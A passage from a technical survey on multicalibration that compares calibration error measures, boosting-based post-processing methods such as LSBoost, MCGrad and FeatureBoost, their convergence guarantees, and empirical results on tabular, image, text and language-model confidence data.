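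The gap was clearer in calibration within groups. The mean squared bias on MMLU's security questions fell from 0.149 to 0.085 with the plain procedure and to 0.024 with the improved one. The improved version beat the plain one on 13 of 16 MMLU topics, but on miscellaneous questions its error was 0.030, compared with 0.026 without any correction. Methods that fit a model in each round use a different approach to avoid much of this repeated binning.

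### Measuring the result

Once the predictor is final, its categories are fixed, so the union bound applies again on untouched test data. At α = λ = γ = 0.1, testing the predictor takes about a hundredth of the data that the oracle needs to find the corrections. This advantage disappears if we use the test results to make more corrections, because the test set then becomes calibration data.

Different measures can rank the same errors differently. For example, a group with equal numbers of people in ten level sets could have any of three patterns of bias. The figures are for this group alone, without sampling noise.

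| Bias in the group | Largest category bias | ECE | Mean squared bias | Kuiper measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 in one level set, none elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 in all ten | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 and −0.05 in turn | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |

The mean squared bias multiplied by the group's share of the population equals the reduction in squared loss we would get by correcting all the group's level sets. Worst-group ECE also includes this share as a factor, so for a group with 10% of the population, the three ECE values become 0.002, 0.005 and 0.005.

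The Kuiper measure, which Guy and colleagues use, does not need level sets. We sort the group's members by prediction and add up their residuals one by one. The measure is the difference between the highest and lowest running totals, including the initial zero, divided by the number of members. It detects biases that persist over a range of predictions, but biases that alternate in sign largely cancel.

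All of these measures are positive on a finite sample, even for a perfect predictor. In a group of 300 people, with ten equal level sets and predictions near 0.5, a perfect predictor has an expected ECE of about 0.073. A predictor with a bias of 0.05 on every prediction has an expected ECE of about 0.083, so ECE would barely distinguish the two. In a group of 3,000, the perfect predictor's expected ECE falls to about 0.023. Its expected mean squared bias in the smaller group is 0.0083, more than three times the real value of 0.0025 in the second row of the table.

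We can find the noise floor for any measure by treating the predictions as the true probabilities, drawing artificial outcomes from them, and calculating the measure on those outcomes. Repeating this many times shows which values a perfect predictor would produce. If the measure takes a maximum over groups, each repetition must take the maximum too.

The maximum over groups is especially noisy because it tends to come from the smallest groups. Guy and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts whether a Californian household has a tablet computer. They measured calibration on up to 1,000 automatically generated groups, some with as few as ten members. Recalibration lowered the Kuiper measure for the whole population from 0.057 to 0.004, about what they would expect from a perfect predictor. But the maximum over the groups rose from 0.41 to 0.53. For the groups that produced these two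 maxima, chance alone would give values of about 0.20 and 0.19.

They therefore divide each group's value by the standard deviation it would have under perfect calibration, then multiply by the corresponding standard deviation for the whole population. With this scaling, the maximum fell from 0.057 to 0.017. The scaling multiplies a group's value by roughly the square root of its share of the population, so a value of 0.3 in a group with a 1% share becomes about 0.03. This is useful for finding the most reliable evidence of miscalibration, but it can hide a severe bias against a small group. For any group that matters in its own right, we should also report the unscaled bias with its standard error.

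## Versions that fit a model in every round

The original procedure corrects one category at a time. Several newer methods fit a model, such as a regression or a set of decision trees, in each round and correct many categories at once. They usually need far fewer rounds, and some need no list of groups. But they differ in which loss they minimise and how often they round predictions, so their guarantees about loss also differ.

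### Level-set boosting

Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, fit a separate regression in each level set. Their algorithm, LSBoost, has four steps:

1. Round the predictions of f0 to multiples of 1/m, so that everyone in a level set has the same prediction v.
2. In each level set, find the function in a chosen class H that predicts the members' outcomes with the lowest squared error.
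3. Replace v with that function's predictions, and round them to the grid.
4. If squared loss fell by at least a set threshold, return to step 2. Otherwise discard the last round and stop.

The class must be closed under affine transformations: if it contains h, it also contains ah + b for any numbers a and b. Linear regressions and regression trees satisfy this. Such a class contains every constant, so the regression in step 2 can always return v, and only the rounding can raise the loss.

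In the four-cell example, let H contain the linear regressions on membership in A and membership in B.

| Round | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (f0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

A third round changes nothing. The original procedure needed four corrections to reach the same predictor.

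Updating all level sets at once can also reach a lower squared loss. In the earlier example where predictions of 0.3 and 0.7 were swapped inside a group G, one-category corrections ended with a loss of 0.25 or 0.23. LSBoost with a regression on membership in G moves the members at 0.3 to 0.7 and those at 0.7 to 0.3 in the same round, which lowers the loss to the irreducible 0.21.

### Why lower loss and a violation are the same thing

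LSBoost does not need a separate auditor, because the loss shows whether a violation remains. Let v be the prediction on a level set, and let all averages be over the set's members.

Suppose first that there is a violation, so some h in H has a nonzero correlation κ = E[h(y − v)] with the residual. Because H is closed under affine transformations, it also contains v + (κ/E[h²])h. By the earlier formula for test functions, this function's mean squared error is κ²/E[h²] lower than that of v.

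Now suppose that some h in H has a mean squared error lower than that of v by δ. Let g = h − v, which is also in H. For each person,

(y − v)² − (y − h)² = 2g(y − v) − g²

The left side has mean δ, so E[g(y − v)] = (δ + E[g²])/2. This is at least δ/2, so g is a violation. Globus-Harris and colleagues state this direction for h itself, which requires also assuming that f is calibrated on the level set.

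A predictor is multicalibrated on H exactly when no function in H has lower squared error than the predictor on any of the predictor's level sets. The corresponding condition in game theory is no swap regret, which means a player could not have done better by replacing every use of one action with another.

The approximate version uses a bound B on h² and a tolerance α. The grid has m = 2B/α, and the run stops when a round lowers squared loss by less than α/(2B). At that point, every h within the bound satisfies

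Σ_v P(f = v) · (E[h(y − v) | f = v])² ≤ α

For 0/1 groups, this makes the worst-group ECE at most √α. To keep the worst-group ECE to at most 0.1, we need α = 0.01, so with B = 1 the grid spacing and the stopping threshold are both 0.005. The general limit is 200 rounds, but it drops to three if the base model has an excess squared error of 0.01, because the first rounding raises that excess to at most 0.015 and each accepted round removes at least 0.005.

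Each rounding can raise the loss by at most 1/m. If the condition above fails, the regressions lower the loss by more than α/B, which is twice the most that rounding can add, so at least half of the gain remains after rounding. The first accepted round also makes up for the initial rounding of f0. From then on, squared loss measured over the population is no higher than that of f0.

### When it reaches the best possible predictor

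Multicalibration on a weak class can leave a predictor far from p*. Globus-Harris and colleagues characterise the classes for which this cannot happen. On any set S of people, the best constant prediction is the average outcome, and the squared error of p* is lower than that of the constant by the variance of p* within S. A class H satisfies the γ-weak-learning condition if, for every S where this variance exceeds γ, some function in H also has squared error lower than the constant's by more than γ.

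Under this condition, LSBoost stops within 2/γ² rounds, with a squared loss at most 2γ above the lowest possible. If the gap were larger, the level sets where f's squared loss exceeds that of p* by at least γ would contain at least a γ share of the population. Regression would lower the loss by at least γ on each of these sets, and so by at least γ² overall. Rounding undoes at most half of that reduction, so LSBoost would not have stopped. For γ = 0.01, it stops within 20,000 rounds with a squared loss at most 0.02 above the lowest possible.

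In the exact case, where γ = 0, the condition is also necessary. If it fails on some set S, the predictor that gives everyone in S the average outcome of S and everyone else their true probability is multicalibrated, because no function in H improves on it in any level set, but it is not the best predictor. In an earlier example, the true probability was 0.7 for people with exactly one of two features and 0.3 for everyone else. No linear regression on the two features improves on predicting 0.5, so LSBoost would stop immediately with an excess squared error of 0.04.

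We cannot check the condition in practice, because it involves the unknown p* and every possible subset. A relative version is easier to use. Suppose that whenever some function in a richer class improves on the constant on a set S, some function in H does too. Then a predictor that is multicalibrated on H is also multicalibrated on the richer class, and its squared loss is at most that of the best function in that class. For example, if a linear regression on many features improves on a constant, at least one of those features correlates with the outcome, so multicalibration on one-feature regressions is enough to match the best linear regression on all the features.

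In their 2023 experiments, Globus-Harris and colleagues compared LSBoost with gradient boosting, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. They used both methods to predict income from 500,000 US census records, with incomes capped at $100,000 and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. When both methods used trees with a single split, LSBoost had a lower squared error on test data throughout the first hundred rounds, and a much lower calibration error. With deeper trees, LSBoost overfitted more than gradient boosting, probably because it fits every level set separately, which leaves only a fraction of the data for each tree.

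### MCGrad: the prediction as a feature

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, fit one model to everyone in each round and give it the current prediction as an extra feature. They developed the method at Meta, where it runs on hundreds of production models. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into a training part and a validation part, and convert the predictions of f0 to log-odds.
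2. Train gradient-boosted trees on the features and the current prediction, and add their output to the log-odds.
3. Multiply the resulting log-odds by a single number, chosen to minimise log loss on the training part.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until log loss on the validation part stops falling.
5. Run the same number of rounds again on all the data.

The user chooses which features to protect, such as age and country, but does not have to define groups. A tree that splits on the prediction and on age can have a leaf for people under 30 with predictions between 0.2 and 0.3, which is a category in the original sense. The trees can also put neighbouring predictions with similar errors in the same leaf, so the user does not have to fix intervals beforehand.

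A single round is usually not enough. If the trees fit perfectly, the new residuals are uncorrelated with any tree that uses the features and the old predictions, but multicalibration requires this for trees that use the new predictions. In the four-cell example with single-split trees, the first round can do no better than the logistic regression on the two memberships, which predicts 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. In the second round, the trees can split on these predictions and move them to 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4.

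Gradient boosting gives each tree a small weight to limit overfitting, which tends to leave the total correction slightly too small. The rescaling in step 3 fixes most of this by multiplying by a factor just above 1, whereas trees would need many splits to approximate a multiplication.

Feeding predictions back also creates a new way to overfit. Among the people with the lowest predictions, a training sample may by chance contain nobody with the outcome. The trees can then lower training log loss by pushing those predictions towards 0, which can greatly increase log loss on new data if the true probability is slightly above 0. Tax and colleagues therefore require the sum of f(1 − f) over the people in each leaf to be at least 20. For small predictions, this sum is about the predicted number of events in the leaf, so a leaf with predictions of 1% needs about 2,000 people. The default settings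 also require at least 160 people in every leaf, so the rule on f(1 − f) matters only for predictions below about 15% or above 85%.

If the first round raises validation loss, the method keeps f0. MCGrad can still harm the base model, although Tax and colleagues conclude that it does not, because validation loss is a noisy estimate and step 5 produces a new model that is not checked on held-out data. Some of Meta's production models got worse, which Tax and colleagues attribute mostly to practitioners' mistakes in setting up training and test data. The check also covers only log loss, and a step in log-odds can raise squared loss.

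### Do the rounds converge?

The MCGrad paper shows that multicalibration error is small once the predictions stop changing, but it does not show that they ever stop. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* supplies the missing proof. The argument is simplest for squared loss with full steps and perfect fits, where each round lowers training loss by exactly the mean squared change in the predictions. These reductions cannot add up to more than the starting loss L₀, so in a run of T rounds, at least one round has a root-mean-square change of at most √(L₀/T).

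Let f be the predictor before that round and f′ the one after it. For any test b(x, f(x)) that the model can represent, the residuals y − f′ have no correlation with b. So

E[b(y − f)] = E[b(f′ − f)]

If b lies between −1 and 1, the absolute value of the right side is at most the root-mean-square change, so f is multicalibrated on the training data with a tolerance of √(L₀/T). Starting from a loss of 0.25, 100 rounds guarantee a tolerance of 0.05. The original definition with α = λ = γ = 0.1 corresponds to a tolerance of 0.0001, which would take 25 million rounds to guarantee.

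The paper proves the same 1/√T rate for smaller steps, imperfect fits and log loss. Imperfect fits add an error that more rounds cannot remove. The log loss result requires the log-odds to stay bounded, and they may not if the trees separate the two outcomes perfectly on the training data. The results on rescaling cover only squared loss, so none of the theorems applies exactly to MCGrad as Meta uses it.

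For squared loss, the changes can shrink by a constant factor in every round, but only if the set of functions the model can represent varies smoothly with the predictions. Ordinary trees don't meet this condition, because a prediction that moves from 0.499 to 0.501 can land in a different leaf. In experiments on five regression datasets, the changes still shrank at a roughly constant rate, though more slowly in later rounds on two of them.

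Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out that the convergence paper gives an average guarantee over test functions, whereas multicalibration has to hold for every one. The theorem bounds the length of a vector that contains one error for each test in a finite set. No single error can exceed that length, so the theorem also limits the worst error. With p tests, the root-mean-square error is at most the bound divided by √p, while the worst error is at most the bound itself. For 100 tests, the limit on the worst error is ten times the limit on the root-mean-square error.

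The convergence paper also bounds the error over the population for log loss. The best number of rounds grows as (n/p)^(1/3) for n examples and p tests, and the error then shrinks as (p/n)^(1/6). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million examples and 100 tests give about 22 rounds and an error of about 0.2, which is too large to be useful. The bound also requires tests that vary smoothly with the prediction, which again excludes ordinary trees. In the experiments, held-out error was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 examples, and after about six rounds on the two with more than 20,000. Further rounds often increased the error, so early stopping is necessary despite the convergence on training data.

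### A single fit with small trees

*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* corrects f0 in a single round with a sum of small trees. Each tree has two levels of splits, one on the value of f0 and one on membership in a listed group. The sum can be zero, which leaves f0 unchanged, so the sum that exactly minimizes squared loss over the population cannot give a higher loss than f0.

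If f0 has finitely many values, such a sum can add any linear function of the group memberships at each value. The fit then matches the first round of LSBoost with linear regressions, before rounding. In the four-cell example, the fit gives 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3.

The earlier guarantee, that worst-group ECE is at most √ε, assumes that a second fit would lower squared loss by very little, which the paper calls loss saturation. The guarantee follows because a second fit could correct the worst group's biases, and doing so would lower squared loss by at least the square of that group's ECE.

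The four-cell example does not satisfy the assumption well. A second fit lowers the loss from 0.23 to 0.22, so the bound on the worst-group ECE is √0.01 = 0.1. This equals the ECE on the whole population, where every prediction is off by 0.1. The paper's software version avoids the problem because it lets both splits of a tree use group memberships. It can therefore single out the people in both groups and reach 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 in one fit.

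An exact fit on a sample would be useless if f0 gave everyone a different prediction, because the trees could correct each person separately and reproduce every outcome. The number of trees and the weight of each one therefore have to limit the fit. The saturation check should use held-out data, because overfitted trees could pass it on the training sample.

### What the updates must be able to express

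Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (September 2026) analyze methods of this type more generally. In their algorithm, FeatureBoost, each round replaces the current prediction u with a(x, u), where a is a function from a chosen class whose squared loss is within τ of the lowest in that class. The algorithm stops when a round lowers the loss by less than α − τ, and it returns the predictor from before that round. It does not round predictions between rounds, so every accepted round lowers squared loss by at least α − τ.

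When the run stops, no update in the class could lower the loss by more than α. Suppose the class allows adding any multiple of b(x)c(u), where b has mean square at most 1 and c lies between −1 and 1. Then the correlation of b(x)c(u) with the residual is at most √α. The guarantee depends on which functions c the class allows. In the next table, K is the number of equal intervals used for the final rounding, and J is the number of intervals for the values of b. The last column assumes exact fits and a starting loss of 0.25, with K = 20 and J = 10.

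| What an update can add to u | Guarantee | Error | Most rounds for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A multiple of b(x), for everyone | Multiaccuracy, without rounding | √α | 25 |
| A multiple of b(x), in one prediction interval | Multicalibration after rounding | K√α + 1/K | 40,000 |
| A multiple of b(x), with a separate sign in each interval | Multicalibration after rounding | √α + 1/K | 100 |
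| A constant, where u and b(x) each lie in a given interval | Level-set multicalibration after rounding | KJ√α + 1/K | 4 million |

The second and third rows give the same kind of guarantee, but the limit on the number of rounds is 400 times lower in the third. An update that covers all intervals at once can correct many small biases together, even if none of them would justify a round on its own. For a target error of ε, the paper suggests K = 1/(2ε) for the second row, which is too small because the rounding term alone would then be 2ε. Taking K = 2/ε leaves half of the target for each term.

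Level-set multicalibration requires the average prediction to be right for every combination of an interval of f and an interval of b. This adds nothing for 0/1 groups, but it is a stronger requirement when b is a score. Suppose f predicts 0.5 for everyone in a level set, and b is 0 for a quarter of them, 0.5 for half and 1 for a quarter. The outcome rates in these three parts are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. The average outcome is 0.5 and b is uncorrelated with the residual, so there is no violation of ordinary multicalibration. Yet the prediction is off by 0.1 at every value of b.

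### Why one rounding remains

FeatureBoost has to round its final predictor to make it multicalibrated. Exact calibration compares each prediction value with the average outcome among the people who receive it. If almost everyone has a different prediction, this amounts to comparing f with p* person by person, and errors that would cancel in a wider interval count in full.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that this can happen at the end of a run. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and divide that range into very narrow strips. The true probability alternates between x + 0.1 and x − 0.1 from strip to strip, with smaller deviations near 0 and 1. Updates that are linear in x within prediction intervals cannot match the alternation across so many strips, so the best fit stays close to f(x) = x. Each predicted value then occurs at essentially one x, where it is wrong by 0.1, so the ECE is about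 0.1. More rounds do not help if there are enough strips.

If we average the predictions within ten equal intervals, the strips cancel and the ECE falls almost to zero. Squared loss rises by about 0.0008, the variance of x within an interval. The proof assumes that each fit returns the function with the lowest loss. A fit that is only nearly optimal could return predictions that are already rounded, making further rounding unnecessary.

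Rounding cannot replace updates that depend on the prediction. Suppose the true probability is 0.4 for x below 0.5 and 0.6 above it, and each update is a linear function of x applied to everyone. The line with the lowest squared loss is 0.35 + 0.3x (the paper gives 0.2 + 0.6x, but its conclusion still holds). Its ECE is about 0.04, and rounding the predictions to ten intervals does not change that. An update restricted to predictions above 0.5 could correct the error.

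### Where the cost of narrow intervals reappears

Narrow intervals still require more data, even without rounding during the run. LSBoost needs more because it fits a separate regression in each interval. FeatureBoost fits one model, but its class must contain functions that distinguish all K intervals, and a richer class needs more data. For trees of depth ℓ on q features, the sample size in the bound grows as (T + 2)²(q2^ℓ + K)², where T is the number of rounds. With ten features and trees of depth 3, doubling K from 20 to 40 raises this sample size by 44%. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon do not claim to improve on the usual rates for boosting methods, which are worse than the optimal ε⁻³, but they expect to need fewer samples in practice because ordinary trees can often already express the necessary updates.

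Feeding predictions back can also make a simple class far more complex. In an extreme example from the same paper, the class contains all constant predictions and one function that reads binary digits. The first round outputs a constant whose digits list everyone's outcomes. The second round reads each person's outcome from those digits, so two rounds can fit any set of outcomes, although neither function is complex by itself. Limiting numerical precision and the size of each update prevents this.

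### Choosing a version

The guarantees in the table assume accurate fits and, except for MCGrad, losses measured over the population.

| Version | What it needs | Guarantee about loss | Guarantee about calibration | Left to tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSBoost | A regression class and enough data in every level set | Squared loss falls in each accepted round | Worst-group ECE at most √α | Regression class, grid, stopping threshold |
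| MCGrad | Features to protect and a validation set | Validation log loss falls until the run stops, but a refit follows | Training error shrinks as 1/√T, for a version without rescaling | Tree settings and minimum leaf size |
| Single fit | A list of groups | Squared loss does not rise | Worst-group ECE at most √ε if a second fit and rounding change the loss by at most ε in total | Number and weight of trees |
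| FeatureBoost | A class that contains the necessary updates | Squared loss falls in each accepted round, but the final rounding can raise it | Worst-case over all tests, after rounding | Update class, stopping threshold, final intervals |

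## What happens on real data

The procedure is usually worth trying if there is labelled data that the base model cannot be trained on. The case for it is weaker if the calibration sample has to come out of the training set, because a model trained on all the data is often about as well calibrated on groups and sometimes more accurate. The studies that measured squared loss before and after post-processing mostly found that it fell. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* argues from theory that multicalibration "can come at little cost in terms of complexity and utility". The experiments broadly support this for squared loss, but less so for accuracy and ranking.

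### When the calibration data comes out of training

In the largest study, *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran post-processing more than 40,000 times on tabular data and 1,700 times on images and text. They asked how best to divide a fixed amount of labelled data between training and post-processing. For some models, they reserved part of the data for post-processing, from 5% to 100% in the tabular experiments, and trained on the rest. They trained the models without post-processing on everything except the validation set.

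The five tabular datasets cover income, bank marketing, credit default, mortgage applications (HMDA) and medical visits (MEPS), with between 10,000 and 200,000 examples each. Each dataset has 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" or "married, over 60", and each group contains more than 0.5% of the data. Hansen and colleagues tested the original procedure and a newer family of algorithms based on two-player games. They also tested ordinary recalibration methods, including isotonic regression, which replaces the predictions with the best-fitting nondecreasing function of the original predictions.

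Their main measure is a smoothed version of ECE, which averages over neighbouring predictions instead of using fixed intervals. They calculated it within each group and reported the largest value. Unlike the worst-group ECE used earlier, this measure does not weight a group's error by its share of the population, so small groups count as much as large ones. The table gives the results on MEPS, using the settings that did best on validation data.

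| Base model | Error, no post-processing | Error, original procedure | Error, game-based | Error, isotonic | Accuracy, no post-processing | Accuracy, original procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 | 86.4% | 83.5% |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 | 86.6% | 83.5% |
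| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 | 85.7% | 83.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 | 71.4% | 83.5% |

Post-processing produced no statistically significant improvement in the first three models, which were already fairly well calibrated. It helped the other three, although isotonic regression helped naive Bayes nearly as much.

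The original procedure has the same error, accuracy and standard deviations for all six base models, probably because the setting that did best on validation data gave all the training data to the procedure and left none for the base model. If so, these figures are for a predictor learned from scratch, and the fall in accuracy from about 86% to 83.5% does not show that corrections damage a trained model. Only 16.9% of the people in MEPS have the outcome, so always predicting "no" would be right 83.1% of the time.

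MEPS is also too small to learn much from. A group with 0.5% of the data has only about 50 members, and fewer in the test set, so chance could explain much of a worst-group error of 0.08.

Across the five datasets, post-processing almost always lowered worst-group error by 0.05 or more for decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes. For neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, the gains were at most about 0.01 on the income, marketing and credit datasets, but between 0.03 and 0.07 on HMDA. The paper therefore goes too far in stating generally that post-processing cannot improve on ordinary training for neural networks on tabular data. For neural networks on HMDA, holding out 40% of the training data gave the lowest worst-group error, but accuracy was about two percentage points lower than with a 10% holdout, which gave the highest accuracy.

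Post-processing did better on images and text, where the datasets were larger. The original procedure reduced worst-group error in five of six experiments:

- For a vision transformer that detects cancer in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02.
- For DistilBERT, a small language model that detects toxic comments, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043, with accuracy unchanged at 91.5%. Isotonic regression did better still, at 0.032.
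- For a network that classifies product reviews, it fell from 0.094 to 0.047, but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. Isotonic regression kept accuracy at 86.3% but only reduced the error to 0.078.

Because of these results, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon ask whether explicit multicalibration is worth the training data it uses up. They suspect that repeated rounding is part of the problem, because each interval must contain enough people.

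### When there is spare labelled data

*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* studies a different situation, in which someone has a finished model and some new labelled data. Its experiments keep the base model's training set fixed and use separate data for the corrections, so the uncorrected model gets no extra training data when post-processing is skipped.

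The paper covers three tasks on US census data, two on images and one on text. The census tasks have about 50 groups each. Three of the six tasks predict a number, such as age or income, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The table compares the base model, the paper's single fit of small trees, and a multiaccurate predictor, which a single linear model can produce.

| Task | Squared loss, before | Squared loss, single fit | Worst-group error, before | Worst-group error, multiaccurate | Worst-group error, single fit |
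|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion type (images) | 0.2262 | 0.1475 | 0.291 | 0.169 | 0.089 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.1831 | 0.1432 | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.087 |
| Toxic comments (text) | 0.0589 | 0.0516 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| Age (images) | 0.0051 | 0.0011 | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.021 |
| Income | 0.0414 | 0.0361 | 0.155 | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| Travel time | 0.0302 | 0.0298 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.032 |

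Squared loss fell on every task, but only slightly for travel time, where the base model's multicalibration error was already low. The paper interprets the travel time result as partly agreeing with Hansen and colleagues, and the results on the other five tasks as evidence that post-processing is necessary in general.

On the three census tasks, however, the multiaccurate predictor achieved 89% to 97% of the single fit's reduction in worst-group error, compared with 51% to 70% on images and text. So a shift for each group could remove most of the bias on the census tasks, and splitting groups by level set added little there.

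Some of the base models were also weak. The skin-lesion model's squared loss of 0.226 is not much better than the 0.25 we would get by predicting 1/2 for everyone. The paper does not test isotonic regression or any other ordinary recalibration method, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement was possible without using groups.

Correcting one category at a time did much worse. The paper tested a variant of the original procedure with six grids. Even with the best grid for each task, the worst-group error was 0.239 for skin lesions and 0.182 for the yes/no income task.

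### MCGrad on public data

Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with the original procedure, the single fit of small trees and isotonic regression on 11 public datasets of 11,000 to 3.2 million examples each. The base model was always a logistic regression. They measured bias in the worst group with the scaled Kuiper measure of Guy and colleagues, which shows how strong the evidence of bias is. They did this for a short list of protected groups and for a large collection of automatically generated groups.

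| Method | Average reduction, listed groups | Average reduction, generated groups | Datasets where it got worse, generated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% | 0 |
| Single fit of small trees | 51% | 11.9% | 3 |
| Original procedure | 36% | 1.4% | 4 |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 9.6% | 3 |

The original procedure and the single fit used the listed groups, and both reduced the bias on those groups much more than on unlisted ones. MCGrad used only the features that define the groups, but it did about equally well on listed and unlisted groups.

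The original procedure left average log loss unchanged at 0.414 but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by about 5%, from 0.668 to 0.637. This ranking measure depends mainly on how many of the people with the highest predictions have the outcome. As an earlier section showed, a correction can lower every strictly proper loss and still make the ranking worse.

MCGrad improved average log loss by 10.4% and the ranking measure by 8.1%. Boosted trees can find many interactions between features that a logistic regression misses, so part of this gain probably comes from replacing a simple model with a better one. The improvement also depended on running several rounds. When MCGrad stopped after one round, multicalibration error more than doubled on six datasets, and log loss rose by about 2% or more on eight.

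### MCGrad in production

Meta's production models are a harder test because their base models are stronger. On one platform, Tax and colleagues ran live comparisons for 27 boosted-tree models that already used Platt scaling, a standard two-parameter recalibration. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them, and Meta deployed those versions. Squared loss before and after MCGrad was available for only three models, and it fell by 0.45%, 1.56% and 7.24%.

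The evaluation on a second platform covered 120 models in one period and 65 in another. Log loss improved for 88.7% of the models in the first period and 80.3% in the second. For each measure, the next table gives the percentage change for the median model and for the model at the edge of the worst tenth.

| Measure | First period, median | First period, worst tenth | Second period, median | Second period, worst tenth |
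|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (lower is better) | −1.39% | +0.02% | −0.86% | +1.75% |
| Precision-recall area (higher is better) | +0.32% | −2.07% | +0.06% | −4.85% |
| ECE (lower is better) | −53.8% | +7.6% | −58.2% | +26.2% |

For a typical model, calibration improved a lot and log loss a little, while the ranking hardly changed. A minority of models got worse, so it makes sense to check each one on recent data before deploying the corrected version. The production results from Meta do not include calibration within groups, so they show that the method is reasonably safe for overall performance, but not that it removed biases against particular groups.

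### Why measured loss can rise when the proof says it cannot

The proof compares the post-processed predictor's squared loss with the original predictor's, over the whole population, and assumes accurate estimates. Experiments that find a trade-off between multicalibration and predictive performance depart from at least one of these conditions.

Holding out data for corrections leaves less for training, so the corrections can start from a worse model. Suppose a model trained on 10,000 examples has a squared loss of 0.100, and the same kind of model trained on 6,000 has a loss of 0.104. Corrections using the other 4,000 examples lower the loss to 0.102. Every correction helped, but training on all 10,000 examples would have given a lower loss. Hansen and colleagues' comparison includes the effect of giving up training data, whereas the experiments with a fixed training set do not. This is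 one reason the two studies reach different conclusions.

Researchers may also report a measure other than squared loss. Hansen and colleagues report accuracy, which can fall even if squared loss improves, as in the earlier lender example.

Estimating a correction from a finite sample adds error, so the correction lowers squared loss on average only if the true bias is larger than one standard error. With 100 equal categories, outcome rates near 1/2 and a bias of 0.05 in each category, that takes more than 10,000 people. This helps explain why the larger image and text datasets gained more than MEPS.

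Running a correction method a second time can slightly increase squared loss on test data. In the experiments with small trees, a second fit raised it from 0.1475 to 0.1492 for skin lesions and from 0.0516 to 0.0517 for toxic comments. The paper presents these figures as confirmation that the first fit left little to gain.

Ye and Li studied this effect on the simulated data from their comparison of auditors, where they knew the best possible predictor. They used small trees to correct a linear model, varied the number of prediction intervals from one to four, and either split the data into four demographic groups or left it whole. Their theorem guarantees that the loss falls if each step has the ideal size, which depends on the true correlation between the test function and the residual. Nobody knows that correlation in practice, so they also tried small fixed steps.

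Early in a run, the fitted corrections capture real bias. Later, they mostly fit noise in the sample, so their true correlation with the residual is close to zero and almost any step raises the population loss. In the simulations, the step sizes added up to nearly the same total at the best stopping point, whether the individual steps were large or small. With more data, the best stopping point came later and the range of acceptable stopping points was wider.

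Ye and Li describe the result as a trade-off between calibration and risk, meaning expected loss. At the best stopping point for each method, the uncorrected predictor had the highest squared error, multicalibration boosting came next, and ordinary boosting had the lowest. Multicalibration therefore reduced the loss from its starting level, but by less than ordinary boosting, which uses the same data only to reduce overall error. Splitting the data into more groups and intervals improved calibration but could slightly increase the error, especially when the resulting cells were small.

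Choosing the stopping point by three-fold cross-validation worked well across the settings tested. Stopping when validation loss no longer improved did slightly worse, because it sets aside more data for monitoring.

### Reliability scores for language models

In October 2026, Fedorova and colleagues applied the procedure to predictions of whether each answer from the language model Qwen3-8B was correct. The base predictor, as in Detommaso and colleagues' study, was the probability the model assigned to "True" when asked whether its answer was right. They used two multiple-choice question sets, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and two short-answer sets, TriviaQA and PopQA.

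They corrected this score with two kinds of groups. For the topic groups, they clustered the questions by meaning, which gave 27 to 42 overlapping topics per question set. The reasoning groups come from ten yes/no questions about the text the model writes before it answers, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. A second language model answered these ten questions without seeing the correct answer.

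The table gives squared loss on held-out questions. The second row, which we calculated from the accuracies in the paper, is the loss from always predicting the overall share of correct answers.

| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same prediction for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Plain recalibration, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
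| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Using both kinds of groups lowered squared loss by 18% to 26% compared with plain recalibration, and by 4.5% to 15% compared with topic groups alone. The improvement within a single topic could be much larger. On PopQA, the mean squared bias in the worst topic was 0.436 with plain recalibration, 0.090 with topic groups alone, and 0.096 with both kinds.

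The uncorrected score was worse than a constant prediction on all four question sets. Plain recalibration fixed most of that, but on MMLU and MMLU-Pro the result was barely better than the constant, so the original score contained almost no usable information there. Most of the final predictor's information about individual answers on these two sets must therefore come from the groups. An ordinary classifier trained on the same group labels might do as well, but the paper does not compare with one.

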